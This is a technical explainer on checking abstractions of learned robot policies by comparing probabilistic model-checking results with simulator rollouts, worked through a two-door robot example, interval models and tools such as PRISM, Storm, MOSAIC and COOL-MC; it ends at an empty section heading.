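# Validating abstractions of learned robot policies by comparing model checking with simulation

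## What is being compared, and why can the two numbers differ?

Probabilistic model checking calculates, from a mathematical model, how likely a system is to reach a goal or run into a failure. It grew out of work in the 1980s on randomised computer programs. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces its later uses from network protocols through airbags and pacemakers to robots.

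Many robots now run on a learned policy, a controller obtained by training that maps what the robot observes to an action. The policy is usually a neural network, which is far too complex to model-check directly together with the physical world around it. Engineers therefore replace the robot, its policy and its surroundings with a much smaller model and run the checker on that. The checker computes a probability, such as a 53% chance that the robot gets through two doors. To test the small model, engineers then run the policy itself many times in a simulator and count the successes. Each run from start to end is called a rollout. The discrepancy is the gap between the predicted probability and the frequency of success in the rollouts. It can come from chance, a mistake in the code, or a model that leaves out something important.

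### From a policy to a finite model

A policy's chance of success depends on the robot and its surroundings as well as the policy, so the object of study is the closed-loop system that the three form together. The network turns a camera image into an action, but whether that action ends in a collision depends on the robot's weight, the floor and the people nearby. The outcome then changes what the robot observes at the next step, and so its next action.

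*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) explains that classical model checking explores every possible execution of a discrete model. This is impractical for a closed-loop system that contains a neural network, because positions and speeds vary continuously and even a small camera image has too many possible values. The number of possible 100-by-100-pixel images in 256 shades of grey has more than 24,000 digits. An engineer also can't inspect a few situations and assume that similar ones will turn out alike because, according to the same survey, learned policies are hard to interpret, generalise poorly to unfamiliar settings and are vulnerable to inputs that an adversary has altered.

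Sorting concrete situations into a finite number of groups gets around this. A concrete situation includes everything that affects what happens next: the robot's position and speed, any internal memory of the policy, and the state of the surroundings. A function gives each situation one label from a finite list, and all situations with the same label form a cell, or abstract state. Banse, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2025), in *Memory-dependent abstractions of stochastic systems through the lens of transfer operators*, require that the cells cover every situation and do not overlap. A finite model with these cells as its states is an abstraction of the closed-loop system.

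Modellers try to keep the number of cells small because every extra detail multiplies the number of states. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) models a children's board game about picking fruit. A cut-down version with two kinds of fruit has 90 states, and the full game has around 22,500.

The simplest kind of abstraction is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state.

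### A robot and two doors

Suppose a robot must pass two doors in sequence, and a run ends when it fails at a door or has passed both. In half the runs, the robot starts well aligned with the doorways and passes each door with probability 0.9. In the other half, it starts misaligned and passes each door with probability 0.5. Its alignment stays the same from the first door to the second. The abstraction omits alignment and has four cells: before door 1, between the doors, through both, and failed.

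The engineer collects 200 rollouts. To keep chance out of the picture for now, let every count come out exactly at its expected value.

| | Aligned | Misaligned | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Pass door 1 | 90 | 50 | 140 |
| Pass door 2 as well | 81 | 25 | 106 |

The four cells capture only the information in the last column. From that column, the engineer estimates that the robot moves from "before door 1" to "between the doors" with probability 140/200 = 0.70, and from there to "through both" with probability 106/140, or about 0.757. Otherwise it moves to "failed", with probability 0.30 from "before door 1" and about 0.243 from "between the doors". These probabilities define the fitted chain.

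### How the checker gets its answer

The quantity being compared is a reachability probability, the chance that a run ever enters a given set of goal states, here the single state "through both". The calculation assigns each state an unknown, the chance of reaching the goal from there. *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) gives the standard rules for these unknowns: 1 for a goal state, 0 for a state from which no path leads to the goal, and for every other state the average of the next states' unknowns, weighted by the transition probabilities. The resulting linear equations have exactly one solution.

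For the two doors, write x₀ for the state before door 1, x₁ for the state between the doors, x₂ for "through both" and x₃ for "failed":

- x₂ = 1
- x₃ = 0
- x₁ = 0.757 · x₂ + 0.243 · x₃ = 0.757
- x₀ = 0.70 · x₁ + 0.30 · x₃ = 0.53

A failed robot stays failed, so without the rule about zeros, the averaging rule would give only x₃ = x₃, which any number satisfies. The checker must first find the states from which the robot cannot succeed, by looking at which states connect to which, and then solve for the rest.

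This example can be solved backwards from the final states because no state repeats, but most models contain loops. Suppose that at each step before door 1 the robot passes with probability 0.63, fails with probability 0.27 and stays where it is with probability 0.10. Then x₀ = 0.63 · x₁ + 0.10 · x₀. The unknown x₀ is now on both sides, and solving for it again gives x₀ = 0.70 · x₁, so the chance of eventual success is still 0.53. The chance of getting through both doors within two steps is lower, 0.63 × 0.757, or about 0.48. A probability with a step limit like this is called a time-bounded reachability probability. The limit matters for any comparison with rollouts because every rollout stops at some point.

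PRISM and Storm are two widely used programs that do such calculations, and both are examples of a probabilistic model checker: a program that computes these probabilities from a model numerically instead of by sampling. The original two-door chain takes a few lines in PRISM's modelling language:

```
dtmc

module robot
  s : [0..3] init 0;  // 0 before door 1, 1 between doors,
                      // 2 through both, 3 failed
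  [] s=0 -> 140/200:(s'=1) + 60/200:(s'=3);
  [] s=1 -> 106/140:(s'=2) + 34/140:(s'=3);
  [] s>=2 -> true;
endmodule

label "through" = s=2;
```

The keyword `dtmc` stands for discrete-time Markov chain. Each line with an arrow lists the possible next states and their probabilities. The query is shorter still:

```
P=? [ F "through" ]
```

`F` means "eventually", so the query computes the probability that the run reaches a state labelled "through" at any point. `F<=2` would require the run to reach it within two steps.

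### When the model leaves choices open

A modeller who cannot, or does not want to, put a probability on everything can use a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP extends a Markov chain by allowing several actions in some states, each with its own probabilities for what comes next. A model checker then computes the best or worst case over all ways of choosing actions. In PRISM's *Robot navigation* tutorial, for example, a robot on a grid of six squares picks a direction and may slip. Its probability of reaching one particular square can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, and narrowing that range requires knowing how the robot chooses.

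In the MDP literature, a "policy" is any rule for making these choices. Applying one in every state turns the MDP into a Markov chain, as Volk and colleagues explain. A learned policy settles the robot's own choices in this way, so any choices left open in an abstraction of it usually represent something else, such as a pedestrian whose behaviour the modeller does not want to guess. An interval MDP also gives each transition probability only as a range, such as 0.65 to 0.75.

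### What counting rollouts gives instead

The engineer could have skipped the chain and divided the 106 successes by the 200 runs, which also gives 0.53. Counting needs no cells or equations, works however complicated the policy is, and gives an estimate with a margin of error. Statistical model checking relies on the same statistics. It draws random runs from a probabilistic model and reports an interval around the observed frequency. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) reviews ways to compute that interval. One of them uses a bound that Okamoto proved in 1959, which is safe but gives a wider interval than necessary. For 200 runs at 95% confidence, the margin is about 0.096 either way. Reducing it to 0.01 with the same formula takes 18,445 runs.

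A model checker has no such margin, because it weights every path through the model by its probability. A failure with a one-in-a-million chance would almost certainly not occur in 200 rollouts, but the equations include it like any other transition. The same calculation gives a value for every state, not only the start, including the 0.757 for a robot between the doors. The methods also differ in how they handle open choices. Random runs of an MDP are not well defined until something settles the choices. If a user samples one in PRISM anyway, PRISM picks uniformly at random among the available actions and prints a warning. The resulting figure describes a robot that chooses at random, and it may be far from the worst case.

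The model checker's result applies to the model, so exhaustively checking its four cells does not cover everything the robot can do.

### The abstraction, the simulator and the robot

The abstraction, the simulator and the robot are easy to confuse. The abstraction is the finite model with its cells and probabilities. The simulator is a program that calculates motion, contact and sensor readings in detail, and it can run the policy itself. The robot is the physical machine. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) uses all three to study a robot that hands objects to a person, though with a hand-built model and no learned policy. It describes a trade-off between realism and coverage. A model checker can cover the whole of a formal model, but such a model leaves out most of the physics. A simulator includes more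 of the physics but can only sample the possible runs. Physical experiments are the most realistic, but time, cost and safety limit how many can be done.

Comparing model checking with simulation tests the abstraction against the simulator. If the simulator uses the wrong floor friction, the two numbers can agree perfectly and both be wrong about the robot.

In "comparing model checking with simulation", "simulation" means running a simulator. In formal methods, the word also names a mathematical relation between two models, in which one model can match every move the other can make. Establishing this relation doesn't involve running anything. PRISM also has a component called a simulator, but it generates random paths through the PRISM model. Comparing the checker's answer with those paths would test the software, but not whether the model resembles the policy.

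### Correct arithmetic on a wrong model

The model checker's arithmetic can also introduce error. Checkers usually solve large models by value iteration. They start with a guess of zero for every unknown state, apply the averaging rule repeatedly, and stop once the numbers barely change. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, point out that this stopping rule can leave the answer arbitrarily far from the truth. Suppose the system has a one-in-a-million chance of leaving a state at each step, and when it leaves, it is equally likely to reach the goal or fail. The true probability of reaching the goal is 0.5. But the first round of averaging only moves the guess from zero to 0.0000005, so a program that stops at changes below 0.000001 stops after that round.

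Interval iteration remedies this by computing a lower and an upper bound on the answer and tightening both until they nearly meet. Kohlen and colleagues have produced a version whose correctness a proof assistant has checked, including the rounding of individual numbers. For a small chain, PRISM can also calculate in exact fractions, which gives exactly 53/100 for the two-door example.

None of this affects the 0.757, which is an average over the 140 robots that stand between the doors. Of these, 90 are aligned and pass the next door with probability 0.9, while 50 are misaligned and pass with probability 0.5, so no individual robot has a 0.757 chance. Merging situations into a cell is harmless if they all have the same probability of moving to each of the other cells. This condition is called lumpability, and the cell between the doors does not meet it.

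When a cell fails this condition, the sequence of cells that a system visits need not behave like a Markov chain, even if the underlying system does. Banse and colleagues give the example of a point that moves round a circle, by a quarter turn plus a little random extra at each step. They divide the circle into two regions. The point can sometimes jump from the second region to the first, but not on the step right after it arrives from the first, because it is not yet far enough round. A Markov chain on the two regions bases the probability of the next region only on the current one, so it gives a positive probability to going from the first region to the second and straight back, which never happens. Banse, Romao and Abate (2022) had earlier warned more generally, in *Data-driven memory-dependent abstractions of dynamical systems*, that building a Markov chain from cells can introduce properties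 that the original system did not have.

A checker cannot detect any of this, since it takes the transition probabilities as input. It also cannot detect when the model's other assumptions are wrong. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about robots that steer by camera. Guarantees for these robots often assume a fixed bound on the vision system's errors, or a single known distribution of conditions, and become invalid when the surroundings change.

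In the two-door case, the chain happens to give the right overall figure because the count of 140 cancels when the two fitted probabilities are multiplied. This leaves 106/200, the success frequency in the rollouts used to fit them. If the starting point is moved so that every run begins misaligned, the true chance of passing both doors drops to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The chain has no variable for alignment, so its equations don't change, and even a model checker that makes no errors still returns 0.53.

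## How is a finite model built from a learned policy, and what does each construction promise?

The 0.53 for the two doors is an estimate, because the model's transition probabilities came from counting rollouts. Other constructions give a range that contains the true probability with a stated confidence, an upper limit that is certain to hold, or the exact probability for a given model of the surroundings. An engineer needs to know which kind of result the model gives before comparing it with a simulator. If a policy fails in 2% of many rollouts and the model gives 10%, the model is probably wrong if the 10% is meant as an estimate, but may be correct if it is meant as an upper limit.

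### Counting transitions in rollouts

The simplest construction needs only a simulator. The engineer runs the policy, records the concrete situation at every step and replaces each record with the label of its cell. For every pair of cells, the engineer then divides the number of moves from the first to the second by the number of all departures from the first. This calculation turned 140 passes in 200 attempts into 0.70.

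The first step is to choose the cells. A grid cuts each variable into equal slices, which is easy, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. A cart balancing a pole has four variables (the position and speed of the cart, and the angle and angular speed of the pole), so twenty slices each make 160,000 cells. Two hundred rollouts of 1,000 steps would supply little more than one transition per cell, even if they were spread evenly. A clustering algorithm instead groups recorded situations that lie close together, so the cells cover the situations the policy actually reaches. A third method sorts situations by risk, for example by the distance to the nearest obstacle, so two distant places share a cell if they are equally dangerous. Published case studies have used both clusters and risk levels. All three methods count transitions between cells in the same way,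 and the counting does not test whether situations in the same cell lead to similar behavior.

The engineer also has to decide what one step of the chain represents. In the two-door chain, each step is one door. A chain built from records taken ten times a second would stay in the same cell on most steps, and a limit of 100 steps would mean ten seconds.

A chain built by counting transitions includes only those that occurred in the rollouts. If no rollout visited a cell, the chain has no transitions into it, so the model checker computes a zero probability of reaching it, even if the policy can. For example, if the robot tips over in one run out of 1,000, the chance that 200 rollouts contain no such run is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. In that case, the fitted chain omits tipping over, and the model checker can't account for it.

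A Markov chain fitted to rollouts can combine transitions from different runs. If one rollout shows a rare skid and another shows a rare failure to recover from a skid, the chain contains a path with both, although no single run took it. The chain can therefore be used to estimate the probability of events too rare to count directly. The estimate is correct only if the chance of recovery does not depend on how the robot came to skid.

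A cell may appear only as the last record of a rollout that ran out of time. It then has an incoming transition but no outgoing ones, so its frequencies would be zero divided by zero. If the engineer makes the robot stay there forever, the run counts as neither a success nor a failure. Adding a transition from the cell to "failed" is more cautious. The engineer can also add imaginary observations. One imaginary pass and one imaginary failure would turn 140/200 into 141/202, about 0.698, and would give a cell without data a fifty-fifty chance, but the checker's result would then depend partly on the imaginary observations. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) does something similar with maximum a-posteriori estimation, which combines the counts with a prior guess.

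### Putting intervals on the counts

A frequency from 200 attempts could easily have come out a little higher or lower, so the engineer can replace each frequency with a confidence interval. The result is an interval MDP. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that this reduces to an interval Markov chain when there are no control inputs left to choose. This is usually the case once a learned policy supplies the inputs.

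The Clopper–Pearson interval is a common choice. For 140 passes in 200 attempts, the 95% interval runs from 0.631 to 0.763. The lower end is the pass probability at which 140 or more passes would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the probability at which 140 or fewer would.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler formula, with a margin of ±√(ln(2/γ)/(2N)) for N attempts and an allowed error probability of γ. For 200 attempts and γ = 0.05, the margin is 0.096, the same as Okamoto's bound, and the interval runs from 0.604 to 0.796. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) uses Clopper–Pearson in all its experiments because the intervals are typically tighter than Hoeffding's. Wilson's method gives an even tighter interval, 0.633 to 0.759, but it can miss the true value more often than its stated confidence allows, especially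 for probabilities near 0 or 1. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) rejects Wilson's method for that reason and accepts wider intervals.

A model has many transitions, and a 95% interval on each does not give 95% confidence in all of them together. The usual remedy is based on the union bound, under which the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the individual chances. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) divides the allowed chance of error by the number of unknown transitions, so that the whole model is correct with the stated confidence.

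The two-door chain has two unknown pass probabilities. (The failure probabilities follow from them.) Each interval therefore gets half of the 5% error:

| | Passes | Attempts | Interval at 97.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 140 | 200 | 0.622 to 0.771 |
| Door 2 | 106 | 140 | 0.666 to 0.834 |

To solve an interval model, the checker finds the lowest or highest result possible when each probability stays within its range and the probabilities leaving each state add up to 1. Storm supports such models, as Volk and colleagues demonstrate. Here the lowest chance of success is 0.622 × 0.666, or about 0.41, and the highest is 0.771 × 0.834, or about 0.64. Counting the 106 successes in 200 complete runs gives a narrower 95% interval, from 0.46 to 0.60. The interval chain is less precise for this one question, but the same 95% confidence covers every question about the chain at once, including the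 chance of success for a robot between the doors.

Dividing the error among 1,000 unknown transitions leaves each with 0.00005, but this raises Hoeffding's margin for 200 attempts only from 0.096 to 0.163. The greater difficulty is getting 200 attempts from every cell. The number of possible transitions also grows quickly with the number of cells. *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) divides the error by the number of actions times the square of the number of states, which is 10,000 for 100 cells and one action.

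The intervals take little computation, since each depends only on the count, the number of samples and the confidence level. *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (2023) calculates all the intervals it may need in advance, stores them in a lookup table, and can produce models with hundreds of millions of transitions. The paper designs controllers instead of checking learned ones, but the table would be the same for both.

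A confidence interval designed for a fixed number of samples loses its stated confidence if an engineer keeps adding rollouts until the interval looks narrow enough. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) instead uses intervals that remain valid while sampling continues.

Zero counts also need special treatment here. If none of 200 departures went to a particular cell, the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0 to 0.018, so it is unclear whether the transition exists. This matters for model checking because the checker first computes which states can reach the goal. The 2022 work on anytime learning sets a small positive minimum probability for each transition in its model. Under one set of assumptions, *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) can choose the number of samples so that every transition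 either has probability exactly zero or has an interval entirely above zero. Its method for nonlinear systems cannot ensure this.

### What the stated confidence covers

The interval from 0.41 to 0.64 accounts for sampling error but not for differences in alignment between starts. The true chance for a misaligned start is 0.25, well below the interval. More rollouts from the original mix of starts would only narrow the interval around 0.53.

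The statistical argument treats each departure from a cell as an independent trial with the same fixed probability. In *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, this follows from the Markov property of the unknown MDP, which the method assumes. A cell that merges aligned and misaligned robots has no fixed probability for the interval to contain, because its pass rate changes with the proportion of each.

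To cover such cells, the engineer needs a limit on how differently their members can behave. One way is to assume a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the outcome changes as the starting situation changes. If the constant is 2 and two situations lie 0.1 apart, their successors under the same random disturbance lie at most 0.2 apart. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) builds an interval MDP this way from noisy observations and uses it to design a controller. The method requires only a black-box simulator and an upper bound on the constant. No Lipschitz constant would hold for a learned policy that chooses between braking and accelerating, because two nearly identical situations on either side of the switching point can lead to quite different ones.

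*Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2022), also about controller design, uses two counts instead of one. Each random sample produces a set of possible successors because some features of the system are uncertain. Sets that lie entirely inside the target cell count towards the lower end of the interval, and sets that lie at least partly inside count towards the upper end. If 130 of 200 sets lie entirely inside and another 20 lie partly inside, the method computes the lower end from 130 and the upper end from 150.

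### MOSAIC: following whole regions through the network

Sampling always leaves some chance of error, which *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) avoids by analysing the neural network's weights. Its algorithm, MOSAIC, computes an upper bound on the probability that a policy fails within a fixed number of steps when started anywhere in a given region. The abstraction is sound, meaning that the true probability is guaranteed to lie within the computed bounds.

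MOSAIC requires a policy that chooses from a finite list of actions and always picks the same action in the same state. It also requires exact equations for how the environment responds. Randomness comes only from faults in executing the action. In the experiments, the robot mistakenly executes each action twice with probability 0.2.

An abstract state is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each variable. From each box, the algorithm does the following:

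1. It finds out which actions the network picks in the box. For a given action, an extra layer makes the network's output negative where the policy picks that action and positive elsewhere. The algorithm computes limits on this output over the whole box. If both are negative, the policy always picks the action there, and if both are positive, it never does. Otherwise the algorithm halves the box and tries again.
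2. It calculates where each piece can go, using interval arithmetic. If the position is between 1.0 and 1.2 metres and the speed is between 0.4 and 0.5 metres per second, then after 0.1 seconds the position is between 1.04 and 1.25. The new box may contain points that the robot cannot reach, but it leaves out none that it can.
3. It adds the new boxes to an MDP, with the pieces as choices and the fault probabilities on the transitions. A box that overlaps the failure region counts as a failure.

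MOSAIC creates boxes as it needs them instead of using a fixed grid of cells, and the boxes can overlap. A model checker then finds the maximum failure probability over all choices of pieces.

Bacci and Parker prove by induction on the number of steps that this maximum is at least as high as the true probability for every concrete state in the box. With no steps left, the claim holds because any box that contains a failed state counts as failed. The inductive step assumes the claim for k − 1 steps and considers a concrete state with k steps left. This state lies in one of the pieces, and the policy picks the same action throughout that piece, so the state and the piece have the same fault probabilities. Each concrete successor lies inside the matching successor box, whose value is, by assumption, at least as high as the successor's true probability. The weighted average for the piece is therefore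 at least as high as the original state's true probability, and so is the maximum over all pieces.

The result can be far too high because the maximum may combine steps that no single run could take in sequence. For example, the checker can use a transition from the left edge of one box and then a transition from the right edge of the next, even if every robot that starts on the left stays on the left.

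The experiments used a pendulum with two variables and a cart and pole with four. The networks had three hidden layers of 64 neurons each. Both analyses looked seven steps ahead, although training episodes could last 1,000 steps. The pendulum model grew to about 225,000 states after Bacci and Parker split some of the boxes further, and took roughly 50 minutes. The cart and pole model had about 75,000 states and took about 30 minutes. *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a doctoral thesis by Bacci (2021), reports that the limit was near zero for most of the cart and pole's starting region, with a few boxes as high as 0.33. Pendulum analyses with longer horizons timed out. Two outcomes per step produce 128 paths in seven steps, before any box is split.

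### Policies that choose at random

Many learned policies choose actions at random, with probabilities that vary from point to point. A box of points therefore has no single probability for each transition. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) instead uses an interval MDP, which records the lowest and highest probability of each action in the box.

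Finding those extremes is an optimisation problem. The network computes a score for each action, then converts the scores into probabilities. Because this conversion is nonlinear, the method optimises the scores instead. It finds their lowest and highest possible values with mixed-integer linear programming, a standard technique for optimising under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers, and converts these limits into probability limits. If an action's probability still varies too much across the cell, the method samples the policy at 1,000 points, uses the samples to choose where to split the cell, and repeats the process.

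An action's probability is highest when its own score is as high as possible and its rivals' scores are as low as possible, so the upper bound should use each rival's lowest score. The formula printed in the paper instead uses one minus that score. For two actions whose scores are both 0, it would give an "upper bound" of 0.27 on a probability of 0.5. The error may be only in the text and not in the program, but rollouts could expose an error of this kind, while a proof about the intended method could not.

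As before, the theorem guarantees that the model's maximum failure probability is at least the true one. Bacci and Parker point out that the lower value the checker can compute for an interval MDP is not necessarily a lower bound on the true probability.

The cells can be rectangles, octagons or more general shapes. To save time, the program can also merge a new cell into an earlier one that contains it. These choices have a large effect on the result:

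| Benchmark | Steps | Cells | Variation allowed in a cell | Merging | Upper limit | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 20 | Rectangles | 0.1 | Yes | 0.63 | 30 |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | Octagons | 0.1 | Yes | 0 | 33 |
| Cruise control | 7 | Rectangles | 0.5 | Yes | 0.62 | 29 |
| Cruise control | 7 | Octagons | 0.33 | No | 0.031 | 152 |
| Pendulum | 6 | Rectangles | 0.5 | No | 0.057 | 69 |

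The ball rows use the larger of two starting regions. With octagonal cells, the analysis shows that the policy never lets the ball stop bouncing within 20 steps, while rectangular cells give an upper bound of 0.63 on the probability that it does. Both results are correct, but the rectangular bound would differ from rollouts by 0.63 entirely because of the shape of the cells.

Neither paper compares its limits with rollouts, so it is unknown how much of a nonzero limit such as 0.057 is real risk. Where the limit is zero, there is no gap to measure.

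### When the surroundings are already a finite model

Some tasks, such as moving a robot on a grid of squares, have finitely many states from the start, so no states need to be merged. To build the policy-induced chain, a program starts in the initial state, queries the policy for an action, adds the states that can follow, and repeats this for each new state. COOL-MC, a tool that connects learned policies to Storm, works this way.

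Gross and Spieker (2024) extend the method to policies that choose actions at random in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*. To get the probability of moving from one state to another, they multiply the probability that the policy picks each action by the probability that the action leads to the second state, then add the products. In their example, a policy at position A picks "up" with probability 0.3, and "up" leads to position B with probability 0.2. No other action that the policy uses leads from A to B, so the transition has probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

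Earlier versions of COOL-MC handled stochastic policies by always taking the most likely action. In a simplified version of the game *Crazy Climber*, this gave a collision probability of 0, but the probability was 1 when the model included all the actions the policy might draw. If the policy will be random when it runs, the model has to include that randomness.

The exact treatment is slower. For *Crazy Climber*, it took 1,313 seconds to build a chain of 40,960 states, while the shortcut took 146 seconds to build one of 8,192. Building the full environment without any policy took 0.4 seconds, so nearly all the time goes into querying the network and assembling the chain. A deterministic policy usually visits only some of the environment's states, which is one of the method's advantages, but the random policy reached all of them.

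A policy's observation may leave out part of the state. *COOL-MC* (2026), a study of bridge maintenance, handles this by keeping the full state in the chain and giving the policy only its observation. In the two-door example, the chain would contain separate states for aligned and misaligned robots even if the policy received the same observation for both. The chain would give 0.53 for the mixed start and 0.25 for the misaligned one.

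That only works if whoever wrote the environment model considered alignment. The policy adds no abstraction error in this construction, so any discrepancy with a simulator has to come from the environment model, apart from chance and coding errors. The modeller may have chosen the wrong probability of slipping, or squares that are too coarse. The model and simulator may also handle unavailable actions differently. If a network picks an action that is unavailable in some state, COOL-MC substitutes the first available one in alphabetical order, so a simulator that ignores the command would behave differently.

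An exact result applies only to the model that was checked. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, had language models write the weights of small policy networks directly, and used Storm to compute how well the policies performed. In one task, a taxi on a five-by-five grid delivers passengers and has to refuel. All six networks written for two deliveries completed both with probability 1. When Gross changed the environment model to require three deliveries, four of the networks still succeeded with probability 1, while the other two succeeded with probability 0. Those two failed in states after the second delivery, where the original model had stopped.

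### Access, cost and large policies

| Construction | Access to the policy | What else it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted chain | Rollouts | Enough visits to each cell | An estimate |
| Interval chain from counts | Rollouts | Cells whose members behave alike, or a limit on how much they differ | A range with a stated confidence |
| MOSAIC and its 2022 extension | All the weights | Exact equations for the surroundings | A guaranteed upper limit |
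| Policy-induced chain | Answers to queries | A finite environment model and a policy without memory | The exact probability in that model |

Constructions that need access to the policy's weights are the hardest to apply to large policies. The networks in the two papers by Bacci and Parker have two or three hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons and take a few numbers as input instead of a camera image. Manganaris and colleagues find that many verification tools accept only simple networks of shallow or moderate depth, while the best robot policies increasingly use transformers and diffusion models. They describe methods based on discrete abstractions as the most formal and the least scalable of those they survey.

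Querying avoids this problem, since the size of the network only affects how long each query takes. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) builds policy-induced chains for language models by querying the model for one action in every reachable state. It fixes the random seed so that the same prompt always produces the same action, and it requires the policy to choose each action from the current state alone. The number of states limits this approach. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) saves memory by building only the part of the model that the policy reaches, but even that part has to be finite and small enough to list. A policy that steers by camera would also need an image for every state, and the modeller would have to choose one from the many possible images.

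Counting requires the least of the policy. It works for a transformer with a long memory as well as for a network of 64 neurons, as long as the simulator can run the policy. If the policy has memory, the cells must summarise it along with the robot's position and speed, and the larger the memory, the more different situations each cell has to merge.

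## How should predicted and simulated probabilities be compared so that a wrong model can fail?

If an engineer builds a chain by counting transitions in a batch of rollouts, the chain's probability of eventual success always equals the share of those same rollouts that succeeded, even if the cells are so crude that the chain is useless for anything else. Comparing the two numbers therefore cannot show that the model is wrong.

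### Why a counted chain reproduces its own rollouts

The cancellation that left 106/200 in the two-door example has a counterpart in every chain fitted this way. For each cell c, let S(c) be the number of rollouts that start there, N(c) the number of recorded visits, and N(b→c) the number of recorded moves from cell b to cell c. A visit begins with either a start or an arrival, so:

- N(c) = S(c) + Σ N(b→c), summed over all cells b

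Each visit lasts one step, and a robot that remains in a cell counts as moving from that cell to itself. If every rollout runs until it succeeds or fails, exactly one move follows each visit to an unfinished cell. The fitted probability p(b→c) is then N(b→c)/N(b), and the equation becomes:

- N(c) = S(c) + Σ N(b) · p(b→c)

Now suppose the fitted chain makes the same number of runs from the same starts, and let V(c) be the expected number of visits to c. Visits in the chain also begin with a start or an arrival, so:

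- V(c) = S(c) + Σ V(b) · p(b→c)

These are the same equations with V in place of N. They have only one solution because every visited cell has a path in the chain to success or failure, the path some rollout took from it. So V(c) equals N(c) for every cell. The expected number of chain runs that enter the goal is Σ V(b) · p(b→goal), which equals Σ N(b→goal), the number of successful rollouts. Dividing by the number of runs gives the success rate.

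The proof holds however situations are grouped into cells. Suppose the engineer merges "before door 1" and "between the doors" into one cell called "still going". The 200 rollouts make 340 visits to it, of which 106 end in success, 94 in failure and 140 in another visit. The chain's probability of eventual success is 106/(106 + 94), again 0.53, even though the merged cell doesn't record whether the robot has passed door 1. The average run length also matches, at 340/200 = 1.7 steps, because the chain reproduces the number of visits to every cell.

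Researchers in reinforcement learning have known a version of this result since the 1990s. *The Optimal Unbiased Value Estimator* (Grünewälder and Obermayer, 2009) traces it to a theorem in *Reinforcement Learning with Replacing Eligibility Traces* (Singh and Sutton, 1996). The value computed from a fitted chain equals the plain average over the observed runs if later rewards count as much as earlier ones and every run that enters the states following the start state has first passed through the start state. Both papers deal with data from a true Markov chain, but the equality depends only on the counts, so it holds for any records that meet these conditions.

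The identity no longer holds if the new runs have different starts, if the simulator stops some rollouts before they finish, or if the engineer adjusts the counts. For example, adding one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure at each door would lower the chain's predicted probability from 0.53 to 0.526. When none of these applies, a mismatch reveals a programming mistake, such as a mislabelled cell. The comparison is worth running to catch such mistakes, but a match is not evidence that the cells are good.

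A model can fail the simple comparison if its probabilities were not estimated from the rollouts. For example, if a modeller set the chance of slipping by hand or took it from an environment model, the model checker's result is not mathematically guaranteed to match the rollouts.

### New rollouts from the same starts

Held-out rollouts, which played no part in building or adjusting the model, do not help much when the engineer is checking eventual success from the same starts. The chain's 0.53 is the success rate of the first batch, so the engineer would be comparing one batch of rollouts with another. The two rates should differ only by chance, and the chain with a single "still going" cell would pass as easily as the chain with four.

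Held-out rollouts are more useful for questions that the identity doesn't settle, especially if the model has many cells. In the extreme case where no two rollouts share a cell, the chain replays each recorded run exactly. It therefore correctly predicts the answer to every question about the first batch, including questions with a time limit, but new rollouts would almost immediately enter cells with no data. Adjusting the cells until the model fits can also cause overfitting. Once a batch has influenced such a change, it is no longer held out, and the next test needs a new batch.

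### Starting somewhere new

A stronger test changes where the runs begin. Suppose the engineer starts the robot at door 2, aligned in half the runs and misaligned in the rest. The true chance of passing is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. The chain gives 0.757, because the robots that reached door 2 in the original rollouts were mostly aligned.

This test works only if the engineer sets up the new situations independently. Many simulators can save a situation and resume from it later, but if the engineer resumed the 140 runs that had reached door 2, the new batch would have the same mix of alignments as the old, and the model would pass.

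Changing the mix at the original start gives a larger difference. If 80% of the robots begin aligned, the true chance of passing both doors is 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.698. The chain still predicts 0.53 because all these robots start in the same cell.

Whether such a failure counts against the model depends on what the engineer meant it to predict. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026), which concerns language models that simulate people in experiments, argues that a validation claim must specify the quantity it is about. It also warns that an average effect of zero can hide individual responses that cancel out. The 0.53 is likewise an average of two success rates, 0.81 for aligned robots and 0.25 for misaligned ones. The test with 80% aligned robots therefore refutes 0.53 as a prediction for any robot in front of door 1, but not as a prediction for the original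 mix of starts.

### Setting a time limit

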